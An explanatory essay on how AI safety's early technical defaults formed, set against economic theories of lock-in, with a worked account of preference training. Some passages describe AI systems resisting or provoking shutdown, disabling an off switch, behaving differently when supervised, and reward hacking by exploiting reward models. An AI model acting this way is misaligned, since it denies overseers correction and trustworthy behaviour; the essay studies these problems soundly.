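# Path dependence in the early technical choices of AI safety practice

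## What were the early defaults, and what did safety research look like before them?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of goals their designers never intended. Between about 2017 and 2023, researchers in the field settled on a shared way of working. A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, not only on the merits of the options. The question is how much of today's AI safety practice path dependence explains. Researchers may keep to their early choices because the choices were good. There may also be lock-in, meaning that each researcher would be worse off leaving the established option than staying with it.

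Four of those choices became defaults, meaning methods or formats that practitioners use unless they have a reason not to:

- Developers train models on people's judgements of which of two or more answers is better.
- Researchers study the resulting models as chat assistants, each playing one helpful character who takes turns with a user.
- They measure safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.
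- They look for failures by red-teaming, which for AI mostly means writing prompts meant to draw out harmful output.

### One request, two models

GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, learned to predict the next word in a large collection of internet text. A model with only this training is called a base model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced a modified version, InstructGPT, and compared the two. One test request was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." The GPT-3 sample that OpenAI printed consists of four more requests of the same type, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, with no explanation. InstructGPT answered in one sentence that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth for everyone to see.

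GPT-3 had done what it was trained to do. Many web pages contain lists of exercises, so the likeliest text after one exercise is another. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making a system behave as people intend), explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." A carefully written prompt could get GPT-3 to answer, but OpenAI's paid raters preferred InstructGPT even when GPT-3 was given such a prompt.

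The difference came from post-training, which covers all training after the prediction stage and shapes a model's behaviour and skills. For InstructGPT, people first wrote good answers for the model to copy. They then ranked several of the model's own answers, and further training pushed the model towards the kind they ranked highly. This second step is called preference training, and its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the full paper on InstructGPT, traces RLHF to work from 2017 and 2020. Post-training was a small addition at the time, which OpenAI put at under 2% of the computing power and data of the prediction stage. In February 2026, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment, described post-training as an increasing focus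 of work on AI capabilities.

A chat assistant is a model that has learned, through post-training, to play the same helpful character across conversations. The word "assistant" was in use by 2022, when Anthropic released a paper on training "a Helpful and Harmless Assistant" (cited in Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

An agent pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. Given the moon-landing request, an agent might search a photo archive, build a set of slides and email them to the teacher. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines an agent as making plans, adapting when outcomes are uncertain, and working with little or no human oversight.

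OpenAI's evidence that InstructGPT was safer came mainly from existing public benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which measures how often models repeat common human falsehoods, InstructGPT scored 0.413 and GPT-3 scored 0.224, where higher is better. On RealToxicityPrompts, which measures offensive text, InstructGPT scored 0.196 and GPT-3 scored 0.233, where lower is better. OpenAI needed human raters to catch the failure in the moon example, because a list of homework questions is neither false nor offensive and neither benchmark would detect it.

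Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary. A red-teamer might ask for something dangerous in the form of a bedtime story for a six-year-old, to see whether the innocent framing gets the system to comply. Official definitions are wider. A 2023 US executive order, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes, applies the term to any organised testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, whether or not it uses prompts.

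### The field from 2014 to 2019

In 2014, almost all work on AI safety took place at two institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. Together they spent $1.75 million that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Spending across the field then roughly doubled each year, to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. By then, more than 50 organisations had some explicit safety programme.

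Most of those programmes were tiny. At the end of 2016 MIRI was the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of them new arrivals, and AI Impacts guessed that OpenAI and Google Brain had about one. The company figures are rough, and the count leaves out mainstream computer science on topics such as verification. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives a later estimate of similar scale. Its model implies about 50 full-time workers in 2015, though a reader who was around at the time recalled at most 30. The analyst accepted the correction, because the model projects each organisation's present staff back to the year it was founded. The same analyst put the field at about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. When the field had only a few dozen people, one research group's taste could decide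 what a large part of it studied.

MIRI's taste was for mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded it in 2000 under another name, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005. As Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recounts, both treated a future AI as an ideal decision-maker that maximises expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. They then worked out what such a machine would do. A result from 2015 about an off switch gives the flavour. Suppose that the designers must assign some utility to the machine's being shut down:

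- If the value is lower than that of carrying on, the machine gains by resisting the switch.
- If the value is higher, the machine gains by behaving so badly that its overseers have to press the switch.
- If the designers tune the value so that the machine is indifferent, the machine has a reason to gamble, taking large risks and forcing a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

No choice of number produces a machine that simply lets people correct it. This argument requires no computer or data, so researchers could make it long before anyone could build such a machine. It also has little to do with deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which had been transforming AI since 2012. MIRI placed little emphasis on deep learning. According to Burden, this was deliberate, because its researchers thought that people already understood such networks too poorly to align them and that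 a rigorous theory had to come first.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, started from human behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, but at the start only the human knows it. Earlier work on inferring goals had assumed that the robot watches a human who acts as efficiently as possible, as if alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not the best way to play. A human who knows that the robot is learning does better to teach, for instance by going through a recipe slowly and showing the step that an expert would skip, and the robot does better to learn actively than just to watch.

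In June 2016 a third approach appeared, from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set aside talk of superintelligence, which they thought could become needlessly speculative, and listed five kinds of accident that researchers could study with the machine learning of the day. Their running example is an office cleaning robot:

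- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way through.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot cannot ask people about every object it might throw away, so it has to act well on rare feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
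- **Distributional shift:** it carries habits from the office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions language models only in passing, as systems that might confidently produce offensive text. Amodei and colleagues expected the danger to grow as systems began to act, and wrote that systems that only make recommendations to a human user usually have limited potential for harm. Six years later, the standard object of safety research was a program that did little except reply to a human user. The 2016 list of problems does not obviously lead to that choice, which is one reason to suspect that events outside the safety agenda influenced it.

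The list did lead to experiments on small game-playing programs. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, introduced a set of miniature worlds covering eight safety problems, on grids of at most ten cells by ten. In each world, the program receives a reward and learns to increase it. The researchers also keep a second score, hidden from the program, that measures what they actually want.

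In the off-switch world, the program loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The direct route crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the program until the episode ends at step 100. A button a little out of the way disables the freezing. If the direct route takes ten steps, for example, an undisturbed run earns 50 − 10 = 40 points and a frozen one earns −100, so the average is −30. A four-step detour to the button always earns 36. The visible reward therefore favours disabling the off switch. The hidden score counts only runs without an interruption, and in those the detour wastes four steps.

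Another of these worlds penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, and the program can observe whether one is. Leike and colleagues compared this to diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. The setup is a toy version of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, which now complicates tests of large models.

The two learning algorithms the team tried became good at collecting visible reward but did badly on the hidden score. This finding is limited because neither algorithm had any way to discover the hidden score, and Leike and colleagues expected the failure. The lasting contribution was the format of test worlds with both a visible reward and a hidden score. The team hoped such worlds would grow into a test suite for benchmarking the safety of different systems, and they cited the image collections MNIST and ImageNet as datasets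 that had sped up machine learning. Burden describes two successors, OpenAI's Safety Gym and a puzzle world named SafeLife.

The format also limited which problems the team covered, as they openly acknowledged. They left out interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), formal verification, scalable oversight and reward learning because these were hard to express as gridworlds, not because they mattered less. So by 2017, the convenience of a test format was already influencing which problems researchers measured.

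The same small circle produced preference training, the first of the four defaults. The reference list of OpenAI's 2022 post credits the 2017 paper on preference training to six people, five of whom contributed to either *Concrete Problems* or the gridworlds. Preference training began as one of several lines of work in this community, and the others later lost ground.

### A forum thread on lock-in

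Some people in the field wondered about lock-in while the defaults were still forming. In 2019 a contributor to an online forum asked for examples of decisions in AI research that a small group of farsighted people could have changed and that would matter for decades. The contributor's main example was that reinforcement learning researchers usually wrote the reward function by hand and adjusted it until the program behaved as intended. The contributor thought it was probably safer to learn the goal from human behaviour or human judgements. But if software libraries and textbooks were all built around hand-written rewards, these alternatives would look esoteric and take extra effort to adopt, and researchers might never switch.

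The contributor did not find the example very convincing. The techniques were not cleanly separate, and the contributor gave a probability of more than 40% that no single one would account for all the major milestones on the way to a general AI. The contributor also predicted that researchers would move to learned rewards in large numbers if DeepMind clearly showed them to be better. For language models, this doubt about the example has held up better than the worry about path dependence. Learned rewards were part of OpenAI's default product within three years, and hand-written rewards did not prevent that. The worry now applies to preference training, since it is the method with the libraries and textbook chapters.

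A commenter in the thread suggested that AI research would probably have arrived at something like deep reinforcement learning whoever had started it, but that AI safety depended more on who came first, because it was young and got little clear feedback about which ideas worked. If the founding ideas had come from Bostrom, from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (who helped develop the two-player game) or from engineers worried about everyday failures, rather than from Yudkowsky and the online community around him, the mathematics of idealised decision-makers might have come late or never. With engineers as founders, the field might have focused on fairness, verification and resistance to adversarial inputs rather than alignment. This thought experiment proves nothing by itself, but it fits the funding record, in which two institutes made up nearly the whole field as late as 2014.

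### Timeline, 2017 to 2023

| Date | Event | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2017 | Christiano, Leike and four co-authors publish *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* | Preference training |
| November 2017 | Leike and colleagues release the gridworlds as groundwork for a safety test suite | Benchmarks |
| September 2020 | RealToxicityPrompts appears, a test of offensive text from language models | Benchmarks |
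| January 2021 | OpenAI offers customers an early InstructGPT, which had learned only from human-written answers | Forerunner of preference training in a product |
| September 2021 | TruthfulQA appears | Benchmarks |
| January 2022 | OpenAI makes the preference-trained InstructGPT its default model for customers | Preference training |
| April 2022 | Anthropic researchers publish their paper on a "helpful and harmless" assistant | Chat assistant, preference training |
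| April 2022 | OpenAI starts using outside red-teamers, with the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 | Red-teaming |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Chat assistant |
| October 2023 | A US executive order defines AI red-teaming | Red-teaming |

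## When does an early choice lock a field in?

The forum contributor who worried in 2019 about software libraries and textbooks was describing a problem that economists had modelled in the 1980s. The economists asked whether a technology could win a whole market by getting ahead early, and whether buyers could end up with something worse than the option they had passed over. Simple arithmetic shows that both are possible in theory, but economists still disagree about how often buyers actually end up worse off.

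### A queue of buyers

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, starts with an island where cars arrive all at about the same time. Drivers may use either side of the road and do not mind which, as long as most others use the same one. For a while the traffic is mixed. Then one side happens to get far enough ahead, and the remaining drivers switch to it. Arthur picks out four features of this outcome:

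- It may be inefficient. The winning side need not be the better one in the long run.
- It is inflexible. A small reward for changing sides will not move the traffic.
- It is unpredictable, even to someone who knows every driver's preferences.
- Small events do not average out. A dog that runs into the road on the first morning can affect which side people use for good.

The formal version replaces the drivers with a long queue of buyers. When a buyer's old machine wears out, the buyer chooses between two new technologies, A and B. Half of the buyers are type R, who have more use for A, and half are type S, who have more use for B. They arrive in random order. Each sale slightly improves the technology sold for later buyers, because makers and users learn from experience.

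In a survey of path dependence, the economic historian Puffert gives a numerical example. A type R buyer gets a payoff of 10 for choosing A or 8 for choosing B, plus 0.1 for every earlier buyer who made the same choice. A type S buyer gets 8 for A or 10 for B, plus the same 0.1 for every earlier buyer who made the same choice.

At first, each type buys the technology it prefers, so A's lead over B rises by one with each R and falls by one with each S, like the score in a game of coin tosses. This lasts until one technology's lead reaches 20, which offsets the difference of 2 in taste because 20 × 0.1 = 2.

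| A's lead over B | Extra payoff from choosing A, type R | Extra payoff from choosing A, type S | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +2 | −2 | R buys A, S buys B |
| 10 | +3 | −1 | R buys A, S buys B |
| 20 | +4 | 0 | Everyone buys A, if ties go to the leader |
| 60 | +8 | +4 | Everyone buys A |

Neither technology is better overall in this example, so from a tie each has a probability of one half of taking the market. By a standard result for fair coin tosses, it takes an average of 20 × 20 = 400 sales for one of them to reach the required lead of 20. An early lead of 5 raises A's probability of winning only to 62.5%, leaving B with 37.5%. This is because, as long as the tosses are fair, the average final lead must equal the present lead. If A wins with probability p, then 20p − 20(1 − p) = 5, which gives p = 62.5%.

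The inflexibility sets in later. If a government pays each buyer of B an extra 1 to keep B in use, type S buyers switch back to B at a lead of 20. At a lead of 60, the payment changes nobody's choice, because type S would need more than 4 and type R more than 8. Both amounts rise with every sale.

Self-reinforcement, in which each adoption makes the next one more attractive, must be strong to produce lock-in. If the benefit from earlier sales stopped growing at 1.5, a type S buyer could never get more than 9.5 from A, against at least 10 from B, and the two technologies would share the market indefinitely. Arthur allows for this case. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, goes further and argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. Page also warns against confusing the next outcome with the final one, since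 past events can influence what happens every year without changing the long-run result. An early choice could therefore set a research community back a decade without changing where it ends up.

Now suppose that all buyers are alike and that B improves faster. A is worth 10 + 0.1n to a buyer and B is worth 8 + 0.2n, where n is the number of people who have already chosen that technology. The first buyer compares 10 with 8 and takes A, and the next compares 10.1 with 8 and also takes A. No one ever chooses B, although both would be worth 12 after 20 adoptions each and B would be worth more after that. The 101st buyer gets 20 from A, but would have got 28 from B if everyone had chosen B. Luck plays no part in this version, because each buyer takes whichever technology is better at the time.

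Arthur cautions historians that when a technology improves with use, its superiority today is weak evidence that it was superior at the start. Petrol cars gained their edge over steam cars in North America between about 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better. Large manufacturers then switched to petrol and widened its lead. Arthur cites engineering studies from the 1970s suggesting that steam, with the same development, might have been as good or better. The same caution applies to a research method that thousands of people have spent years tuning.

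### David's three conditions

The model shows that lock-in can happen, but not that it ever has. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) offered a historical case, the standard keyboard, whose top row of letters begins with QWERTY.

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had worked out most of the QWERTY layout by 1873 while trying to stop his machine's type bars from jamming. The arms maker E. Remington and Sons manufactured the machine, but it sold poorly. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without the jamming problem were coming onto the market. Some of them used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row had ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

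Touch typing arrived late in the 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's layout from the outset. Typists learned the layout that offices had, and offices bought the layout that typists knew. By the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, just as better engineering was removing the mechanical reason for it. David names three conditions behind this:

- The parts of the system are interrelated. A keyboard is worth much less to an office without a typist who knows it.
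- There are returns to common use. Every extra QWERTY machine made QWERTY skills more valuable, and every extra trained typist made the machines more valuable.
- The investment is hard to reverse. Typists could not easily retrain their fingers.

The switching cost of an established method is what it takes to leave it. In the 1890s, this cost was low for typewriter makers, who could fit a different keyboard cheaply, but high for typists, who would have had to relearn how to type. Makers of rival machines therefore began to offer QWERTY.

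David wrote that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence was a keyboard layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists who switched to it reportedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

### Liebowitz and Margolis's objection

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing studies and found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. As Puffert recounts, they showed that David had relied on dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that found a 2% to 6% advantage for Dvorak. The experiments they considered more reliable implied that retraining typists could never pay for itself.

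In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis also object that Arthur's theory assumes buyers look only at the next payoff and nobody owns either technology. An owner of technology B who foresaw its advantage would sell it cheaply at first and recover the money later.

The example with identical buyers shows how cheap this can be. The owner of B has to offer the first buyer a discount of 2, the second 1.8, and so on down to 0.2 for the tenth, for a total of 11. After that, B needs no discount. Over the first 100 buyers, B yields a total payoff of 1,790 and A yields 1,495, so the owner could easily recover the 11. If the owner waits until A has 100 buyers, B needs 60 discounted sales at a total cost of 366.

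*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) argues that rational expectations about what later buyers will choose can make lock-in worse. If everyone expects technology A to win, that expectation alone makes buying A sensible.

Liebowitz and Margolis then separate three claims that people tend to run together under the name of path dependence. They number them as degrees and illustrate them with the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Beta:

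- **Harmless (first degree).** An early choice has lasting effects, but the path is as good as any other. This would describe the victory of VHS if the formats had been equally good.
- **Regrettable only in hindsight (second degree).** Another path turns out to have been better, but nobody could have known that in time. Beta might have had a potential for improvement that no early buyer could foresee.
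- **Avoidable error (third degree).** People knew, or could have found out, that another path was better, and they had a feasible way to take it, but did not. Most buyers might have preferred Beta while each was unaware that the others did too.

Liebowitz and Margolis count an error as a market failure only if it was avoidable, and they doubt that anyone has found a real case. Their account of the contest between Betamax and VHS is evidence against the idea that being first is enough to win. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had little competition in the American market for nearly two years. VHS machines arrived in the summer of 1977 with a four-hour recording time, twice as long as Beta's, and were outselling Beta within months.

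Laboratory evidence is mixed. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had volunteers choose between two competing platforms, sometimes giving the worse one a head start. In sixty runs, according to their summary in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), the volunteers never got stuck on the inferior platform. Heggedal and Helland (2012) replicated this, then raised some of the payoffs that players receive when they fail to settle on a common platform. The changes seemed minor and did not affect which platform was better, but the result no longer held. Groups can therefore coordinate on the better platform after a bad start, but apparently not under all conditions.

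The best candidate for a costly lock-in is the small, antiquated wagon that British railways used to carry coal until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports research by Peter Scott suggesting that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and regulation required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the old wagons. The small wagons went out of use only after the government nationalised both the railways and the coal industry. The delay may not have been an avoidable error, because Scott did not work out whether changing the rules earlier would have cost less than it saved.

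Defenders of path dependence, Puffert among them, reply that avoidable error was never their main claim. Adopters usually have to choose before anyone knows how the options will develop, and lock-in can happen before they find out. An outcome that is regrettable only in hindsight may still be very harmful. This reply seems right for AI safety, because the field aims to prevent serious harm and working with inferior methods matters a great deal even if nobody was to blame for choosing them.

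### What remains of QWERTY

Newer research has undermined the idea that the QWERTY layout itself was an accident. On Sholes's machine, neighbouring type bars were likely to jam if the typist struck them in quick succession. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay used an 1896 Remington to count how often the text of *A Tale of Two Cities* calls for two neighbouring bars in a row. This happens 158 times with QWERTY, or about once in 860 words, compared with 5,099 times with Dvorak's layout and 9,649 times with an alphabetical one. QWERTY was close to the best available solution to Sholes's jamming problem.

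*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) concludes that economists should stop using QWERTY as the model case of an inferior standard. It also quotes a letter that bears on how hard it is to switch layouts. In November 1872 Sholes's partner, James Densmore, tried out a changed keyboard and complained that "I had to unlearn as well as learn". By the end of the letter he was getting used to it and thought the change made little difference. Switching was evidently easy for Densmore, who typed by looking at the keys.

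That fits David's account better than Galbraith and Kay's conclusion might suggest. David knew that the layout began as a way to stop jamming. In his account, chance came in later, when touch typing made switching harder and its teachers happened to use a layout that would soon lose its mechanical purpose. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered this part of the argument. They suggested that the makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so at the time.

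In the modest case that remains, a sensible choice lasted longer than the reason for it, and the loss is small. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, put the loss at about 10%, which is more than the figures Liebowitz and Margolis cite. Their claim that switching would cost more than it gained still stands, so on their scale the case is at most regrettable in hindsight.

### From markets to research

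*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) applies a similar argument to computer science. Hooker says an idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, and not because it is better than other ideas.

Neural networks are the main example. Researchers invented backpropagation, the central training method, as early as 1963, and had most of the algorithms for deep networks by the end of the 1980s. The field took about three more decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction. Hooker attributes much of the delay to hardware. Training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the general-purpose processors of the time had to fetch those numbers from memory through a narrow channel. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, can do many such multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor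 cores to classify images of cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. Hooker suspects that the long popularity of rule-based AI was linked to these languages. Hardware can also favour some neural networks over others. Capsule networks, a newer design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips, which chip makers have optimised for the operations that standard networks use.

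The hardware lottery delayed neural networks for a long time but did not foreclose them. An alternative is foreclosed when it was workable but became impractical because people adopted another one first. Neural networks only had to wait for an unrelated industry to produce the right chip. Nearly all the known cases are recoveries, but this is a selection effect, because people mostly recognise a neglected idea as a good one after somebody has revived it. Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

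Civilian nuclear power may be closer to a case of foreclosure. According to Puffert's summary of Robin Cowan's work, engineers adapted the dominant light-water reactor from submarine power plants in a Cold War rush to show that nuclear technology had peaceful uses. Their experience with the design then made it the rational choice for each new reactor. Cowan argued that other designs might have been better with as much development.

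In a market, the owner of a technology can subsidise it early and collect the profit later. Liebowitz and Margolis rely on this as the remedy for lock-in, but it is largely missing from research because nobody owns a published method. A rich laboratory or a public funder can partly make up for this. Arthur suggested that a central authority could pay for exploration along promising but less popular paths.

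Researchers also find out how good a method is mainly by working on it, whereas a buyer can often compare two products before choosing. In a model of Cowan's that Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits, so an option that nobody tries stays undeveloped and its merits stay uncertain. Shared code, datasets and benchmarks can then give the method already in use a further advantage, as the supply of trained typists did for QWERTY.

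Skills are an investment too, and scholars may be as reluctant as typists to abandon them. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David suggested that his fellow economists resisted historical explanations partly because they had already invested in learning to think another way.

Other features of research make lock-in less likely. Researchers gain credit for novelty, so the hundredth paper on a method usually earns its writer less credit than the first, the reverse of Arthur's increasing returns. Researchers can also use several methods at once. Abandoned ideas stay in print, so a newcomer can pick them up decades later without anyone's permission. AI safety is also small enough for a few organisations to change course together, which British railways and collieries could not easily do.

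AI researchers sometimes also use "path dependence" to mean how strongly a single model's behaviour depends on the order in which it learned things or on other details of its training run. They might test this by training the same model several times from different random starting points and checking whether the results behave alike. This is separate from whether a field is locked in, since a field could be locked in to a training method that produces nearly the same model every time, or could choose freely among methods whose results vary from run to run.

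### Four tests

For each of the four defaults of AI safety, the theory suggests four things to check.

1. **Was another option available?** People at the time must have had a workable alternative, given their tools and knowledge. If they did, and could easily have taken it, the choice was contingent. An alternative that became practical only ten years later does not count.
2. **Did adoption reinforce itself?** Each new user must have added something that made the method more attractive to the next, such as tools, data, trained people or comparable results. Popularity alone is not enough, since many groups may pick a method independently because it works.
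3. **Is leaving costly?** The best evidence comes from people who have left or tried to, and from what they had to rebuild. If the defaults depend on one another, as keyboards and typists did, the cost of leaving one of them may include changes to the rest.
4. **Was the alternative better, and could people have known it?** This separates a harmless choice from one that is regrettable in hindsight, and both from an avoidable error. It is the hardest test to apply, because a fair comparison needs two methods with similar amounts of development behind them, and a field that has settled on one of them seldom pays to develop the other.

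## How does training on human preferences work, and how did it become standard?

People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and easier to write one than to define "good" precisely enough for a computer. Preference training relies on this. In its classic form it has four steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person reads both and picks the better one.
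3. After collecting thousands of such choices, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give any answer a score that fits them.
4. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The developer can then collect people's choices between the improved model's answers and repeat the process. Step 4 may need scores for millions of answers. Having people judge them all would be too expensive, so the reward model scores them instead.

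### Turning choices into scores

The scores have no natural unit. They get their meaning from a formula that links them to people's choices:

P(first preferred) = σ(r1 − r2)

Here P(first preferred) is the probability that a person picks the first answer, and r1 and r2 are the scores of the two answers. The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The constant e is about 2.718.

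Suppose the reward model gives one explanation of the moon landing a score of 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that a person would pick the first explanation 73% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

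To fit the scores, the developer computes a penalty of −log P for each recorded choice, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the person picked. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first explanation and 1.31 if they pick the second. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty over all the choices.

### Raising the score without drifting

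The last step trains the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ ρ)

The symbol π (pi) stands for the model in training and ρ (rho) for the model it started from. The expected reward is the average score of the answers that π produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of ρ. It is the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to ρ's, averaged over the answers that π produces, and it is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from ρ.

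*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact solution. Under the best π, each answer has a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β), where ρ is the answer's starting probability and r is its score.

Take two answers that are equally likely at the start, with scores of 1 and 0, and let β be 0.5. The better answer's weight grows by a factor of e^(1/0.5) = e² = 7.39, and the other's stays the same. The probabilities are then 7.39/8.39 = 88% and 1/8.39 = 12%. Neither staying put nor always giving the better answer does as well:

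| Probability of the better answer | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward − 0.5 × KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (no change) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The result depends heavily on the starting model. If the better answer had begun with a probability of 1%, the same calculation would have raised it only to about 7%. A smaller β makes the shift larger. A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to compute the solution directly, so developers approximate it with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

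The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those that people have judged. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested this by training a series of models against one reward model with progressively weaker penalties. People liked the results better after light training, but with more training their actual preference fell while the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. This is reward hacking, as with the cleaning robot that switches off its own vision, but here the trained model exploits the reward model's errors.

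### Older ideas

Very little of this was new in 2017. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose. The formula for turning choices into scores comes from a 1952 article by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) also traces it to control theory and psychology. The mathematics of choosing actions for their long-run payoff, which Richard Bellman published in 1957, comes from control theory, the engineering of self-regulating systems. The words "reward" and "reinforcement" come from psychologists' experiments on how animals learn.

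Computer scientists had been training programs on human feedback since at least 2009. Paul Christiano and his co-authors wrote that their 2017 algorithm followed the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014. The earlier systems were much simpler, with at most four moving parts to control and features that the researchers had chosen by hand. The 2017 team's contribution was to scale up the approach. In an interview with TIME, Christiano credited a community of researchers, especially in robotics, who were already working out how to learn goals that are hard to specify.

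### From backflips to instructions

The 2017 experiments used simulated robot tasks and Atari games, not language models. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the one that showed better behaviour. The program in training had no access to the task's true score. On eight robot tasks, it needed only 700 comparisons to nearly match a program that did have access. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program learned most of them to some degree, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

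The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour nobody knew how to reward with a formula. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the programs did. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost at about $36 for labour and $25 for computing, so human judgement was no longer the main obstacle.

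The paper cites Bostrom's and Amodei's worries about misaligned goals as motivation. It also describes the method as a special case of the Berkeley game between a human and a robot. This is a large restriction, because the human can only state preferences, not teach by demonstration.

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. People chose the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. After 5,000 such choices, GPT-2 learned to write happier or more vividly descriptive text, and raters preferred its text to the original model's at least 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summarising news articles. After 60,000 choices, the model had become what the team call a "smart copier", and its summaries consisted almost entirely of sentences lifted from the article. Raters preferred these to summaries written by people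 84% of the time, though they were not what the researchers wanted. The instructions had told raters to penalise mistakes but not copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check.

The 2020 team therefore worked much more closely with its raters. It sent them comparisons in large batches, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the raters agreed with the researchers. The raters compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. 61% of the time, people preferred the summaries written by a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a common measure of its size) to those written by the original posters. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

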